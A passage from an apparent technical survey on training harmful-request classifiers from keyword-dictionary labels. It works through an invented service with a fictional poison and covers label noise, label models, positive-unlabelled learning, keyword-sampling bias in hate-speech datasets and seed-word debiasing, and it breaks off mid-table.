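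The dictionary becomes one such function, which returns "harmful" on a match and otherwise abstains. A second function might return "harmless" when the request mentions an exam or a museum, and a third might return "harmful" when the user wants something to go unnoticed by a doctor or vet. Abstention allows each function to cover only the cases its author had in mind. Without it, the second function would have to label every other request harmful.

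Ratner and colleagues describe a set of functions by three figures. Coverage here is the share of texts that get at least one label, overlap is the share that get more than one, and conflict is the share that get contradictory labels. Their own applications, all in extracting information from text, differed widely:

| Task | Functions | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in news | 40 | 29.4% | 1.4% | 0.15% |
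| Genomics | 146 | 53.6% | 26.7% | 2.05% |
| Pharmacogenomics | 7 | 7.7% | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| Disease names | 12 | 53.3% | 31.8% | 0.98% |

In the news task, 40 functions rarely labelled the same text, so most labels rested on a single function. In pharmacogenomics, the functions contradicted each other on about nine in ten of the few texts that more than one function labelled. Developers should check how often functions overlap and conflict before trusting any method that combines them, because such methods can only use the texts where functions overlap.

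Since the functions are ordinary code, a developer can read a bad one and repair it. Li and colleagues automate the repair with a few dozen labelled examples. Their software changes as few of the functions' outputs as it can while making the functions accurate enough on those examples. It fixed the "star" function by adding a condition, so that a review containing both "star" and "one" counts as negative. It also added a condition to a function that had treated "money" as a sign of a bad review and so misjudged a customer who called a pool the best money the family had ever spent.

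### What a match establishes

*Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates keyword labelling with news articles. An article containing "Canberra" is probably about Australia, and one containing "Boston" is probably about the United States, unless it means the Boston in Lincolnshire. Keywords work fairly well here because the label is the article's subject, whereas a request classifier needs a label for the requested act.

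Schwarz's labelling rubric makes this distinction explicit. A request is harmful if fulfilling it would materially enable, facilitate or carry out harm. Dangerous vocabulary alone is not enough, and neither is harmful material that the user wants to analyse, translate, moderate or inspect for defensive reasons. The labeller considers authorisation only if the request mentions it, and marks the request "uncertain" if the action, its target or its likely effect is unclear. Under this rubric, a moderator who wants help sorting forum posts about veltrane has made a harmless request, even if every post contains the name.

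Schwarz then measured how much classifiers depend on a request's topic. The tests used 450 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, and the main results come from a set of 70 pairs. Two of the classifiers used only text statistics, one based on words and short phrases and the other on short runs of characters. Both learned from 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions.

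AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On broad test data, the word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.976 and the character classifier 0.987. On the 70 pairs, they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

At the threshold chosen in advance, the word classifier flagged 51 of the 70 harmful requests and 46 of the 70 harmless ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of harm by only 51/46, or about 1.1. In the invented service, where the dictionary matches 60% of harmful requests and 0.54% of harmless ones, a match multiplies the odds by 111. The figures are compatible because nearly all of the dictionary's 111 comes from separating requests about poisons from requests about everything else. Among requests that all mention veltrane, a match on "veltrane" does not change the odds of harm.

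Schwarz also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text, and these had a milder version of the same problem. Across five language models, their AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. They caught at least 66 of the 70 harmful requests but also flagged between 48 and 69 of the harmless ones.

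Words did contain useful information about the act. When Schwarz trained the word classifier on other pairs from the same set, its AUROC on pairs it hadn't seen was 0.955. The classifier had failed earlier because its training examples differed in subject as well as in harm, and the subject was easier to learn. The 0.955 may overstate the classifier's performance, though, because language models wrote the pairs and may have phrased the harmful and harmless versions in regular ways that the classifier could learn.

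The work is also limited because Schwarz is the only author, had submitted the paper but not yet published it in a journal, and had no second person check the labels. A language model used as a second judge matched 94.2% of the labels, but it rated the two requests in a pair as having the same form in only 72.1% of its readings. The pairs are deliberately difficult, so the error rates apply to chemists, nurses and moderators whose harmless requests contain listed terms, but not to everyday traffic, where most harmless requests aren't close to a dangerous subject.

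### What to do with unmatched requests

A classifier needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones, and Schwarz's results show that the choice of harmless examples matters a lot. A dictionary of dangerous terms doesn't directly supply any harmless examples. The developer can label unmatched requests as harmless, leave them unlabelled, or take harmless examples from elsewhere.

Labelling them harmless is easiest, and on the invented service it is correct for all but 400 of the 994,000. Mintz and colleagues similarly drew a random 1% of the pairs that Freebase didn't list as related and used them as examples of unrelated pairs. They accepted that Freebase had omitted some true relations, but expected this to have little effect on the classifier.

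The same 1% sample from the invented service would contain 9,940 requests, about four of them harmful. Four wrong labels among nearly 10,000 would be negligible if they were scattered at random, but all four are on harmful requests without a listed term, the kind the developer hopes the classifier will learn to catch. The sample also contains no harmless requests with a listed term, because the dictionary has labelled all 5,400 of those harmful. Listed terms therefore appear in the training data only in examples marked harmful.

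Leaving unmatched requests unlabelled avoids teaching the classifier that the 400 missed requests are harmless. Ren, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification*, take this approach with five collections of texts, including spam comments, film reviews and news articles. Their rules match between 56% and 88% of the texts, depending on the collection. The classifier learns from the labels on matched texts, and on unmatched texts it learns to keep its predictions consistent with its earlier ones. They report that this raised accuracy on unmatched texts by at least 9%. They criticise the standard use of Snorkel because it trains the classifier only on matched texts, which leaves it weak on the rest.

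Their rules, however, vote for every class. A film review can match a rule for praise or a rule for complaint. A dictionary of dangerous terms votes only for "harmful" and covers 0.6% of the invented service's requests. If the developer leaves the other requests unlabelled, every training label is "harmful", and the classifier can minimise its errors by labelling every request harmful. To avoid this, the developer has to write functions that vote "harmless" or use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains on known positives and an unlabelled mix of positives and negatives.

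Harmless labels from a separate trusted source are almost certainly right. But if the harmless examples are about recipes and holiday plans while the harmful ones are about poisons and malware, a classifier can separate the two by subject. It may even learn differences in style between the two collections that are unrelated to harm. Schwarz used Alpaca as the trusted source, and the sharp fall in AUROC on the matched pairs shows this danger.

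A trusted source should therefore include harmless requests about the dangerous subjects. The best place to find them is among the dictionary's matches, nine in ten of which are harmless on the invented service. Someone who reads 500 matches, at a minute each, will find about 450 harmless ones in a little over eight hours. Each corrects a wrong label, and together they give the classifier examples of people mentioning veltrane for ordinary reasons. The developer can combine them with a random sample of unmatched requests, which represents everyday traffic but adds a few wrong labels.

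### Majority vote and the label model

The simplest way to combine several functions' labels for the same request is majority vote, which ignores abstentions and takes the most common label. Ren and colleagues use it to produce their starting labels, before their model learns how reliable each source is. Majority vote counts every function equally, so two careless lists of slang can outvote a rule written by a toxicologist.

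Another old solution is to put the functions in order and use the label from the first one that doesn't abstain. Experts often spent weeks or more tuning three systems that Ratner and colleagues had built this way. When Ratner and colleagues kept the same functions but replaced the fixed order with a statistical model of the votes, F1 rose by an average of 2.34 points.

This statistical model, usually called a label model, estimates how reliable each function is and weights its votes accordingly. In the simplest version, function i gives a label with probability βᵢ, and the label is correct with probability αᵢ. The model assumes that, once we know the true label, the functions make their errors independently. If vᵢ is 1 for a harmful vote, −1 for a harmless one and 0 for an abstention, then

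odds of harm = starting odds × ∏ (αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ))^vᵢ.

A vote from a function that is right 90% of the time multiplies or divides the odds by 9, while a vote from one that is right 60% of the time changes them by a factor of 1.5. One vote from the more accurate function therefore outweighs votes from five of the weaker functions, which together change the odds by a factor of about 7.6 (1.5⁵).

The surprising part is that the model can estimate the accuracies without any clean labels. It does so from how often the functions agree. Take three functions that always vote, are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and are equally accurate on both classes. If their errors are independent, the first two agree on 74% of texts, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Call these rates g₁₂, g₁₃ and g₂₃. Then

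(2α₁ − 1)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1) = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

which gives α₁ = 0.9, provided that we assume the function does better than chance. The developer can observe all three agreement rates without knowing a single true label. Ratner and colleagues find the accuracies by a more general method, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable, but the information comes from the same place.

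This method works only if the functions are independent. Suppose the first two functions are dictionaries that share most of their terms. Each is right 70% of the time, but they agree on 98% of texts because they make the same mistakes. The third function is also right 70% of the time and is independent of both. The formula now estimates the accuracy of each dictionary at 99% and that of the third function at 58%. The dictionaries' overlap has inflated their estimated accuracy, so the model will let them overrule the only independent evidence. Developers can easily cause this problem by drawing several lists from the same knowledge base.

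Ratner and colleagues let the user declare such relationships. The user can mark two functions as similar, mark one as correcting or reinforcing another, or specify that two never label the same text. The model then estimates the strength of each relationship. Declaring them raised F1 by 2.3 points on the task of finding disease names, but the user has to notice the relationships first.

Rare harms also fit the simplest version badly in other ways. Ratner and colleagues' first theoretical guarantee assumes two equally common classes and functions that label 30% to 50% of texts with 80% to 90% accuracy. They say these ranges roughly match their experience. The invented dictionary labels 0.6% of requests, and 10% of its labels are right. Its abstentions also carry some information, because it never votes "harmless" and a harmful request is less likely to go unmatched than a harmless one. The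 more general form of their model can represent a one-sided function like this, but it still has to learn from votes on a million requests, of which only about 1,000 are harmful.

### One combination worked through

A developer who knows roughly how often each function fires can do the calculation by hand. The starting odds of harm on the invented service are 1 to 999. A dictionary match multiplies them by 111, which gives 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%.

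Suppose a second function matches words about poisoning, such as "dose" and "symptoms", and fires on 70% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. When it fires, it multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.70 / 0.05 = 14. If the two functions are independent, a request on which both fire has odds of 14 to 9 of being harmful, or a probability of 61%.

But people who ask harmless questions about veltrane also write about doses and symptoms. Suppose the second function fires on 35% of the harmless requests that match the dictionary, and still on 70% of the harmful ones. It then multiplies the odds by only 0.70 / 0.35 = 2, which raises them to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. The overall rate of 5%, though correct, does not apply to requests that have already matched.

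The counts for all one million requests show where the two assumptions differ. In both cases, the second function fires on 70% of harmful requests whether or not they match the dictionary:

| Dictionary | Second function | Harmful, if independent | Harmful, if dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Fires | 420 of 690 (61%) | 420 of 2,310 (18%) |
| Match | Abstains | 180 of 5,310 (3.4%) | 180 of 3,690 (4.9%) |
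| No match | Fires | 280 of 49,960 (0.56%) | 280 of 48,340 (0.58%) |
| No match | Abstains | 120 of 944,040 (0.013%) | 120 of 945,660 (0.013%) |

The dependence matters little except on requests where both functions fire, which are the ones the developer would most like to trust as harmful examples. Majority vote does worse under either assumption. Neither function ever votes "harmless", so a single vote is always a majority and every request that triggers either function is labeled harmful. More than 54,000 requests get this label, of which 880 (about 1.6%) are harmful.

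The developer can detect the dependence by counting how often the second function fires on the 6,000 matched requests. If the functions were independent, it would fire on about 690 of them, or 11.5%. In the dependent case, it fires on 2,310, or 38.5%. A label model that used the 70% and 5% rates and assumed independence would instead estimate that about 52% of the matched requests were harmful, because that share would also produce a rate of 38.5%. The developer can rule out this estimate by reading a few hundred matches, of which about one in ten will be harmful.

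The error carries over into training. Ratner and colleagues train the final classifier on probabilities instead of hard labels. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the penalty for a given prediction is

p × (penalty if harmful) + (1 − p) × (penalty if harmless).

With the correct 18% probability of harm, the 2,310 requests that trigger both functions count as about 420 harmful requests. With the mistaken 61%, they count as about 1,400, and the classifier learns that most people who mention veltrane and a dose are asking for dangerous help.

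## What errors the labels contain

The quickest way to produce training labels is to mark every dictionary match as harmful and every other request as harmless. On the invented service, the labels would contain these errors:

| Label | Requests | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6,000 | 5,400 | 90% |
| Harmless | 994,000 | 400 | 0.04% |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 5,800 | 0.58% |

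Overall, 99.4% of the labels are right, but harmful requests are so rare that labeling all one million requests harmless would be right 99.9% of the time. Training on the 5,400 harmless requests labeled harmful makes the classifier flag requests from nurses, historians and tea drinkers. The 400 harmful requests labeled harmless are only 0.04% of the 994,000 harmless labels, but they are 40% of all the harmful requests.

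### Why a spot check looks reassuring

Suppose a reviewer checks 500 random requests with each label. About 450 of the harmful labels turn out to be wrong. Among the 500 harmless labels, the reviewer can expect to find 0.2 errors, and the chance of finding none at all is

(1 − 400 / 994,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

Finding no errors in a sample of 500 harmless labels is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 0.6%. At that rate, the 994,000 requests would include about 5,900 missed harmful ones, and the dictionary's recall would be 9% instead of 60%. The developer will probably still conclude that the harmless labels are fine and spend any remaining time on the harmful ones. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 400 errors, the reviewer would have to read about 7,400 requests, which would take 124 hours at a minute each.

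The spot check estimates what share of the harmless labels are wrong, but the developer needs to know what share of the harmful requests are labeled harmless.

### Errors that depend only on the class

We need the flip rates to work out what a classifier learns from such labels. A flip rate is the share of a true class that gets the wrong label. On the invented service, it is 40% for harmful requests and 0.54% for harmless ones, the latter being the dictionary's false positive rate.

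The simplest theory assumes class-conditional noise. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the idea to gamma-ray astronomy, defines this as random label flips whose probability depends on an example's true class but not on its features. Under this assumption, every harmful request would have the same 40% chance of being labeled harmless, whatever its wording.

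Write x for the text of a request and "label = 1" for a harmful label. A request can get a harmful label in two ways. It may be harmful and keep its correct label, or it may be harmless and get the wrong one. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(label = 1 | x) = 0.6 × P(harmful | x) + 0.0054 × (1 − P(harmful | x))

= 0.0054 + 0.5946 × P(harmful | x).

A classifier trained on a very large number of these labels would learn the left-hand side of the equation. The right-hand side increases linearly with the true probability of harm, so requests that are more likely to be harmful would still get higher scores, even though nine in ten of the "harmful" labels are wrong.

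The threshold does have to change. A request with a 50% probability of harm scores 0.0054 + 0.5946 × 0.5 = 0.303, so a developer who wants to flag everything above 50% should set the threshold at 0.303. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only requests with at least an 83% probability of harm. Other thresholds convert in the same way, so a developer who wants people to review every request above a 10% probability of harm should set the review threshold at 0.065.

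*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) calls it well known that the best classifier under class-conditional noise differs from the best one under clean labels only in its threshold. The developer still needs the flip rates to find the right threshold, and can't calculate the 40% without knowing how many harmful requests the dictionary missed.

The line's slope, 0.5946, is 1 minus the sum of the two flip rates. If the sum were 1, the slope would be zero and every request would get the same score. If it were more than 1, the ranking would be reversed. Theorists therefore assume that the sum is below 1. On the invented service it is 0.405, which seems safely below that limit.

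### Errors that depend on the words

The errors in dictionary labels, however, are systematic rather than random. A request for help poisoning a dog will always get a harmless label if it contains no listed term, and a question about which treaty banned veltrane will always get a harmful one because "veltrane" is listed.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analysed the general case, in which flip rates can vary with the text as well as the class. With a(x) for the flip rate of harmful requests with text x, and b(x) for that of harmless ones, the equation becomes

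P(label = 1 | x) = (1 − a(x)) × P(harmful | x) + b(x) × (1 − P(harmful | x)).

For a dictionary that matches exactly, these are the flip rates:

| Requests | Harmful flipped | Harmless flipped | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a match | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Without a match | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All, on average | 40% | 0.54% | 40.5% |

The two rates add up to 1 for every text, even though the average looks acceptable. Menon and colleagues point out that, when this happens, the probability of a harmful label no longer depends on the probability of harm. Here, the probability of a harmful label is 1 for every request that matches the dictionary and 0 for every other request. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would reproduce the dictionary, and more training data of the same kind would only bring it closer to doing so.

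Errors that depend on the text aren't always this damaging. Menon and colleagues proved that such errors leave the ranking intact if, roughly speaking, they are most common where the true class is hardest to judge, as one would expect from human labellers. To test a version of this, they took images of handwritten sixes and sevens, removed the most ambiguous ones, and flipped about 30% of the training labels, mostly for digits that were easy to confuse. A standard linear model trained on these labels still classified 94% of new digits correctly, and a method designed for such noise reached 96%. Only 0.58% of the dictionary's labels are wrong, but the errors follow a consistent pattern that the classifier can learn.

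Most methods for learning from noisy labels assume some limit on the noise, because unlimited noise can destroy all the useful information. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) makes a typical assumption, that the most likely class for each example is still the most likely after the noise. A dictionary violates this assumption whenever a plainly harmful request contains no listed term, because the dictionary labels it harmless. Developers who use a method described as "robust" should therefore check which limit it assumes.

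### Propensity and the two selection assumptions

The developer can avoid many of these false labels. Suppose reviewers read all 6,000 matches, which takes 100 hours, and keep the harmful label on only the 600 that deserve it. The developer leaves the 994,000 unmatched requests unlabelled instead of labelling them harmless. This is close to the usual setting for positive-unlabelled learning, because every labelled example is truly positive.

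The central quantity in this setting is propensity, the probability that a truly harmful request receives a positive label, given its text:

e(x) = P(label = 1 | harmful, x).

Its average over all harmful requests is the label frequency, c. On the invented service, c is 600 out of 1,000, or 0.6.

Most methods assume that positives are "selected completely at random", which means that every harmful request has the same propensity. As Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain, this assumption is popular because it lets developers use ordinary classifiers with little change. Harmless requests never get a positive label once reviewers have checked the matches, so P(label = 1 | x) = c × P(harmful | x), and therefore

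P(harmful | x) = P(label = 1 | x) / c.

The developer trains a classifier to predict which requests have a positive label, treating unlabelled requests as negative, and divides its scores by 0.6. A score of 0.3 becomes a 50% probability of harm. This threshold is only slightly lower than before, because the false positives that the reviewers removed had added just 0.0054 to every score.

To use the correction, the developer has to know c, the share of all requests with a positive label divided by the share that are harmful. The developer can count the first share, but the second is usually unknown. The 600 labelled requests could be 60% of 1,000 harmful ones or 6% of 10,000. Bekker and Davis list extra assumptions that would determine c. One is that some recognisable group of requests is entirely harmful, so that the labelled share of that group equals c. Suppose everyone who asks how to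 hide a poison from a vet means harm, and 30% of these requests have a positive label. The developer would conclude that c is 0.3 and that there are 2,000 harmful requests in total. If the true number is 1,000, the estimate is too high because these users use listed names less often than other harmful users do.

Estimates of this kind are also too coarse for rare harms. In the earlier *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), Bekker and Davis compared nine ways of estimating the share of positives. The best was off by an average of eight percentage points, on datasets where about 10% to 76% of examples were positive. The error might be smaller in absolute terms for a rare class, but the developer of a request classifier is trying to distinguish a share of 0.1% from a share of 1%.

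The same paper introduced a weaker assumption, "selected at random", under which propensity can vary with the text. The correction then becomes

P(harmful | x) = P(label = 1 | x) / e(x).

The name is a little misleading, since the selection can be heavily biased as long as the bias depends only on the text. The approach works well when the developer knows the propensity, for example because a rule determines which requests get reviewed. Suppose reviewers read every match on a formal chemical name but only a random half of the matches on the nickname "blue kettle". A harmful request that matches only the nickname has a propensity of 0.5. If the classifier gives that request a 0.2 probability of having a positive label, its probability of being harmful is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

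### What the data cannot reveal

If the dictionary is exact and reviewers read every match, propensity is 1 for harmful requests that contain a listed term and 0 for those that don't. The correction would then divide zero by zero for any request without a listed term.

Propensities that are low but not zero also cause problems. In *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022) calculated how many more errors a trained classifier might make than the best possible one. Their guarantee requires every positive example to have a propensity above some minimum, and it depends on the size of the training set multiplied by that minimum. If the minimum is 1%, getting the same guarantee as with full labelling takes roughly 100 times as much data. If the minimum is zero, no amount of data gives a guarantee. They also proved that, in the worst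 case, no other method could do much better.

Coudray and colleagues also describe when a developer can skip the correction and treat unlabelled examples as negative. According to a result they credit to Cannings and colleagues, this is safe at a threshold of 0.5 if every text that is more likely harmful than not has a propensity of at least 1 / (2 × P(harmful | x)). The propensity must therefore be at least 0.5 for a request that is certain to be harmful, and at least 0.71 for one that is 70% likely to be harmful. Requests with a listed term easily meet this condition, but requests that are probably harmful and contain no listed term never do.

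The deeper problem is that the same dataset is compatible with very different numbers of missed requests:

| | No misses | The invented service | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with a match | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Harmful requests without a match | 0 | 400 | 9,400 |
| Dictionary's recall | 100% | 60% | 6% |

In all three cases, the developer has the same million texts, 600 positive labels and 994,000 unlabelled requests. No calculation on this dataset can distinguish the cases without an added assumption or new labels. Bekker and Davis note that a model with a propensity of 1 everywhere, combined with a classifier that predicts the labels, explains such data perfectly. On the invented service, that model corresponds to the first column, so finding the best fit gives no grounds for rejecting the conclusion that the dictionary missed nothing.

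Statistical tests don't solve the developer's problem either. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test based on the fact that, if selection is completely random, the labelled positives should look like all the positives. A developer can tell without the test that dictionary labels fail this condition, because every labelled positive contains a listed term and no unlabelled positive does. The test would also struggle to find the missing requests. It requires the share of positives, known or estimated, and it fills in the unknown positives with the unlabelled examples that a classifier rates as most similar to the labelled ones, so harmful requests written in quite different words would be chosen last.

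### When the simpler model returns

Results improve if the developer hides the matched words from the classifier. The developer can split each request into two parts, a record of whether it contains a listed term and the text with any listed terms removed. For example, "How do I make veltrane at home?" becomes a match plus "How do I make ___ at home?"

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) studied examples that come in two parts like this. Their main case was web pages, where one part was the words on a page and the other was the words in links to it. They considered what happens if the two parts are independent given the class. For requests, this would mean that within each class, harmful or harmless, the rest of the text doesn't help predict whether there was a match.

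If that holds, a match is equivalent to a randomly flipped label for the rest of the text. With p for the share of requests that are harmful, m for the share that match, and q for the share of matches that are harmful, their formulas give

P(match | harmful) = q × m / p = 0.1 × 0.006 / 0.001 = 0.6

P(match | harmless) = (1 − q) × m / (1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.006 / 0.999 = 0.0054.

Because of the independence, these rates apply whatever the rest of the text contains, so

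P(match | rest) = 0.0054 + 0.5946 × P(harmful | rest).

This is again the equation for class-conditional noise, so the classifier ranks requests correctly. It could catch a harmful request that contains no listed term, because it has learned from the surrounding words.

Blum and Mitchell proved that, under this condition, a weak cue and unlabelled examples are enough to train a classifier to any desired accuracy. The proof also requires that each part alone determines the class and that the type of classifier used can learn from randomly flipped labels. Requests often don't meet the first requirement. "How do I make ___ at home?" is harmful if the missing word is "veltrane" and harmless if it is "bread". From the rest of the text, a classifier can at best give the average probability of harm for all such questions.

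They also doubted the independence condition. It seemed plausible for web pages, because different people usually write a page and the links to it. But they remarked that their theorem made the condition look less plausible, because the condition would allow so much learning from so little information. Independence is harder to believe for requests, because one person writes both parts.

Blum and Mitchell's experiment suggests that a method based on this idea can still help when its assumptions are only roughly true. They used 1,051 pages from university computer science departments, 22% of them course home pages, and started with 12 labelled examples. Two classifiers, one for each part, took turns labelling new pages for training. Their combined error rate was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when they learned from the 12 examples alone. Blum and Mitchell called the results preliminary, and course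 pages were about 220 times as common in their data as harmful requests are on the invented service.

### Requests that name an agent and requests that describe it

Whether the condition holds depends on why the dictionary missed a request. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 harmful requests name a dangerous agent and the other 300 only describe what it should do:

| Harmful requests | Total | With a match | Share | With a match, if independent |
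|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an agent | 700 | 600 | 86% | 420 |
| Only describe it | 300 | 0 | 0% | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 600 |

The condition is plausible for the 700 requests that name an agent. The dictionary missed 100 of them because they use a nickname or synonym that nobody had listed. Replacing "veltrane" with an unlisted nickname in "How do I make veltrane at home?" changes only the name, so a classifier that learns from the original question can recognise the reworded one.

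The assumption that a match is independent of the rest of the text won't hold exactly even here. The chemical dictionary that Hettne and colleagues tested missed systematic names far more often than everyday ones. If trained chemists use systematic names and also phrase their questions differently, the rest of the text will help predict whether there is a match.

The condition fails completely for the 300 requests that only describe the agent. A person who asks what to mix into a neighbour's dog food describes the poison instead of naming it because they don't know its name or don't want to use it. None of these requests will match the word list, however many the developer collects, so the classifier gets no harmful examples with such wording.

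Dividing by the average recall of 60% gives wrong probabilities for both groups, even after reviewers have checked the matches. Suppose a request named an agent before the name was removed, and has a 50% probability of being harmful. Its probability of having a positive label is 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43, and dividing by 0.6 gives 72%, which is too high. A request that only describes an agent, with the same 50% probability of harm, has no chance of a positive label, so its estimate stays at zero. A developer who treated the groups separately could correct the first by dividing by 0.86, but couldn't correct the second by division because its estimates are all zero.

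The condition can also fail among harmless requests. Suppose 2,000 people ask which treaty banned some substance, and 1,500 of them name a listed poison. These questions match 75% of the time, although under the simple model harmless requests match 0.54% of the time whatever their wording. A classifier trained on the unchecked matches, with the names removed, would score "Which treaty banned ___?" at 0.75 and the question about dog food at zero, even though the second is far more likely to be harmful. Reading the matches would correct the treaty question's score but not the dog food question's.

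A developer can test the condition with a small set of harmful requests collected without the dictionary, by sorting them into those that name an agent and those that only describe one, then counting the dictionary matches in each group. In the invented example, 20 requests of each kind would produce about 17 matches in the first group and none in the second, so 40 requests would be enough to reveal the problem. Requests found with the dictionary are useless for this test because they all match.

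### What happened to hate-speech datasets

Hate-speech researchers have already had to work with data collected from word lists, because hateful posts are also rare. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) explains that a random sample of tweets would contain a negligible share of them. Researchers therefore looked for tweets that were already likely to be hateful. Davidson and colleagues (2017), for instance, used an online lexicon of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, according to *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021).

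When people label the posts that a lexicon has found, they remove most of the false positives, as the reviewers of the 6,000 matches did in the invented service, but nobody looks at the posts that the lexicon missed. Some false positives can also remain. *Examining a hate speech corpus* describes a corpus in which people who quoted a hateful tweet to object to it could get the same label as its author. About 30% of the tweets labelled as hateful contained "RT", the sign of a retweet.

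*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) proposes a measure called relative coverage, which it describes as the percentage of a dataset's hateful posts that contain no known hate word. If researchers collect only posts that contain known hate words, relative coverage is 0%. A dataset by Founta and colleagues, who combined keyword searches with random sampling, scored 10.40%. (The published formula divides by the number of hateful posts that do contain a known hate word, so the share of all hateful posts would be about 9.4%.) On the invented service, 40% of harmful requests contain no listed term. A test set made up only of requests that match the list would contain none of these, so the dictionary's recall on that test set would be 100%.

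Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that classifiers' scores on popular datasets dropped sharply in more realistic tests. Sampling bias was most noticeable in datasets that researchers had built by searching for likely abuse instead of sampling at random, and it was worse in datasets with more implicit abuse. Some classifiers had learned to associate harmless topics such as sport with abuse, because the searches had found abusive posts in discussions of those topics. Sampling may not explain the whole drop, since datasets also differ in the websites and users they draw on.

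*Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021), which describes a shared competition in detecting hate speech, notes that a keyword list written by hand restricts the data to topics and words that its writers remembered. This fits the keyword experiments of King and colleagues. The overview also cites evidence that models with the best results on such data do much worse on test sets collected with different keywords. The competition's organisers therefore tried to depend less on chosen words.

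The closest parallel to a request that describes a poison without naming it is abuse that contains no abusive words. *Implicitly abusive language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021), a position paper, reports that classifiers detect this kind of abuse poorly and argues that the existing datasets make it difficult to learn. It recommends dividing implicit abuse into subtypes and studying each separately. A developer could do the same with harmful requests, starting with those that ask for a poison by describing its effects.

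## Training a classifier that learns more than the list

A classifier that fits dictionary labels perfectly only reproduces the dictionary, so the developer wants one that departs from the labels where they are wrong and also recognises harmful requests that contain no listed term.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show the failure with film reviews. Their rule labels a review positive if "incredible" appears in it more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise abstains. It labels only 6% of reviews. They trained two classifiers on those labels. One was a bag-of-words classifier, which sees the words in a review but not their order or meaning. The other was a simple linear classifier that received each review as a list of numbers from SentenceBERT, a language model that gives similar numbers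 to texts with similar meanings. This is how often each was right:

| Test reviews | Share of reviews | Rule | Bag of words | SentenceBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, rule gives a label | 4% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, rule gives a label | 2% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, rule abstains | 46% | – | 100% | 85.8% |
| Positive, rule abstains | 48% | – | 0% | 74.9% |
| All | 100% | – | 50.1% | 81.8% |

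The bag-of-words classifier reproduced the rule and labeled all other reviews negative. The same kind of classifier reached 84.9% when trained on correct labels, so it could have done better. The SentenceBERT classifier came fairly close to the 89.4% it reached with correct labels, although almost all the test reviews lacked the two words used to label its training data.

Classifiers need few examples to pick up a cue like this. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes experiments in which an actor's name appeared only in training reviews with one sentiment. When 1% of the training reviews contained such names, the classifier misjudged every review that paired a name with the opposite sentiment. Even 0.1% had a significant effect. On the invented service, "blue kettle" alone appears in 0.27% of requests, and the dictionary labels all of them harmful.

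Testing the classifier on more dictionary labels won't reveal whether it has only relearned the dictionary, because a classifier that has done so gets a perfect score. The developer should instead count how many flagged requests contain no listed term. Swapping a word in a request and comparing the scores also helps. If a question about the history of veltrane scores 0.9 and the same question about salt scores 0.1, the classifier is relying on the name.

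### Removing the matched words

The most direct remedy is to hide the listed words during training. Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, tested this with a method they call SimSeed. It uses a small list of seed words for each class and labels each text with the class whose seed words appear in it most often. Some of these labels are wrong. For example, a newsgroup post about car options got the label "computer" because it mentioned "power windows" and "windows" was a seed word for computing.

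On the 20 Newsgroups collection, sorted into five broad topics, 12.5% of the labels were wrong. A classifier trained on all the labels, right and wrong, reached 80.1% accuracy. When Dong and colleagues used the true labels to remove the wrong ones, accuracy rose to 90.6%, so selecting labels better could raise accuracy by up to about ten points.

Developers don't have the true labels, so they often train a classifier on all the data and keep the labels it is most confident about. This works badly when the labels come from seed words. To find out why, Dong and colleagues made a second set of labels by randomly flipping true ones, matching the seed labels' error rate overall, within each class, and between each pair of classes. The classifier's confidence was a good guide to which labels were right in this second set, but not in the seed set. Since the error rates matched, the number of errors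 can't explain the difference. The classifier had learned from the seed labels that "windows" means computing, so it was confident about posts that the word had mislabelled.

SimSeed's remedy is to delete from each text the seed words of the class it was assigned to, and train a classifier on what remains. That classifier can't rely on the seed words, so its confidence depends on the rest of the text. Dong and colleagues kept the half of the labels with the highest confidence and used them to train the final classifier. The table gives its micro-F1, which is the same as accuracy when every text has exactly one label:

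| Dataset | Wrong seed labels | Delete seed words | Delete random words | Keep only correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
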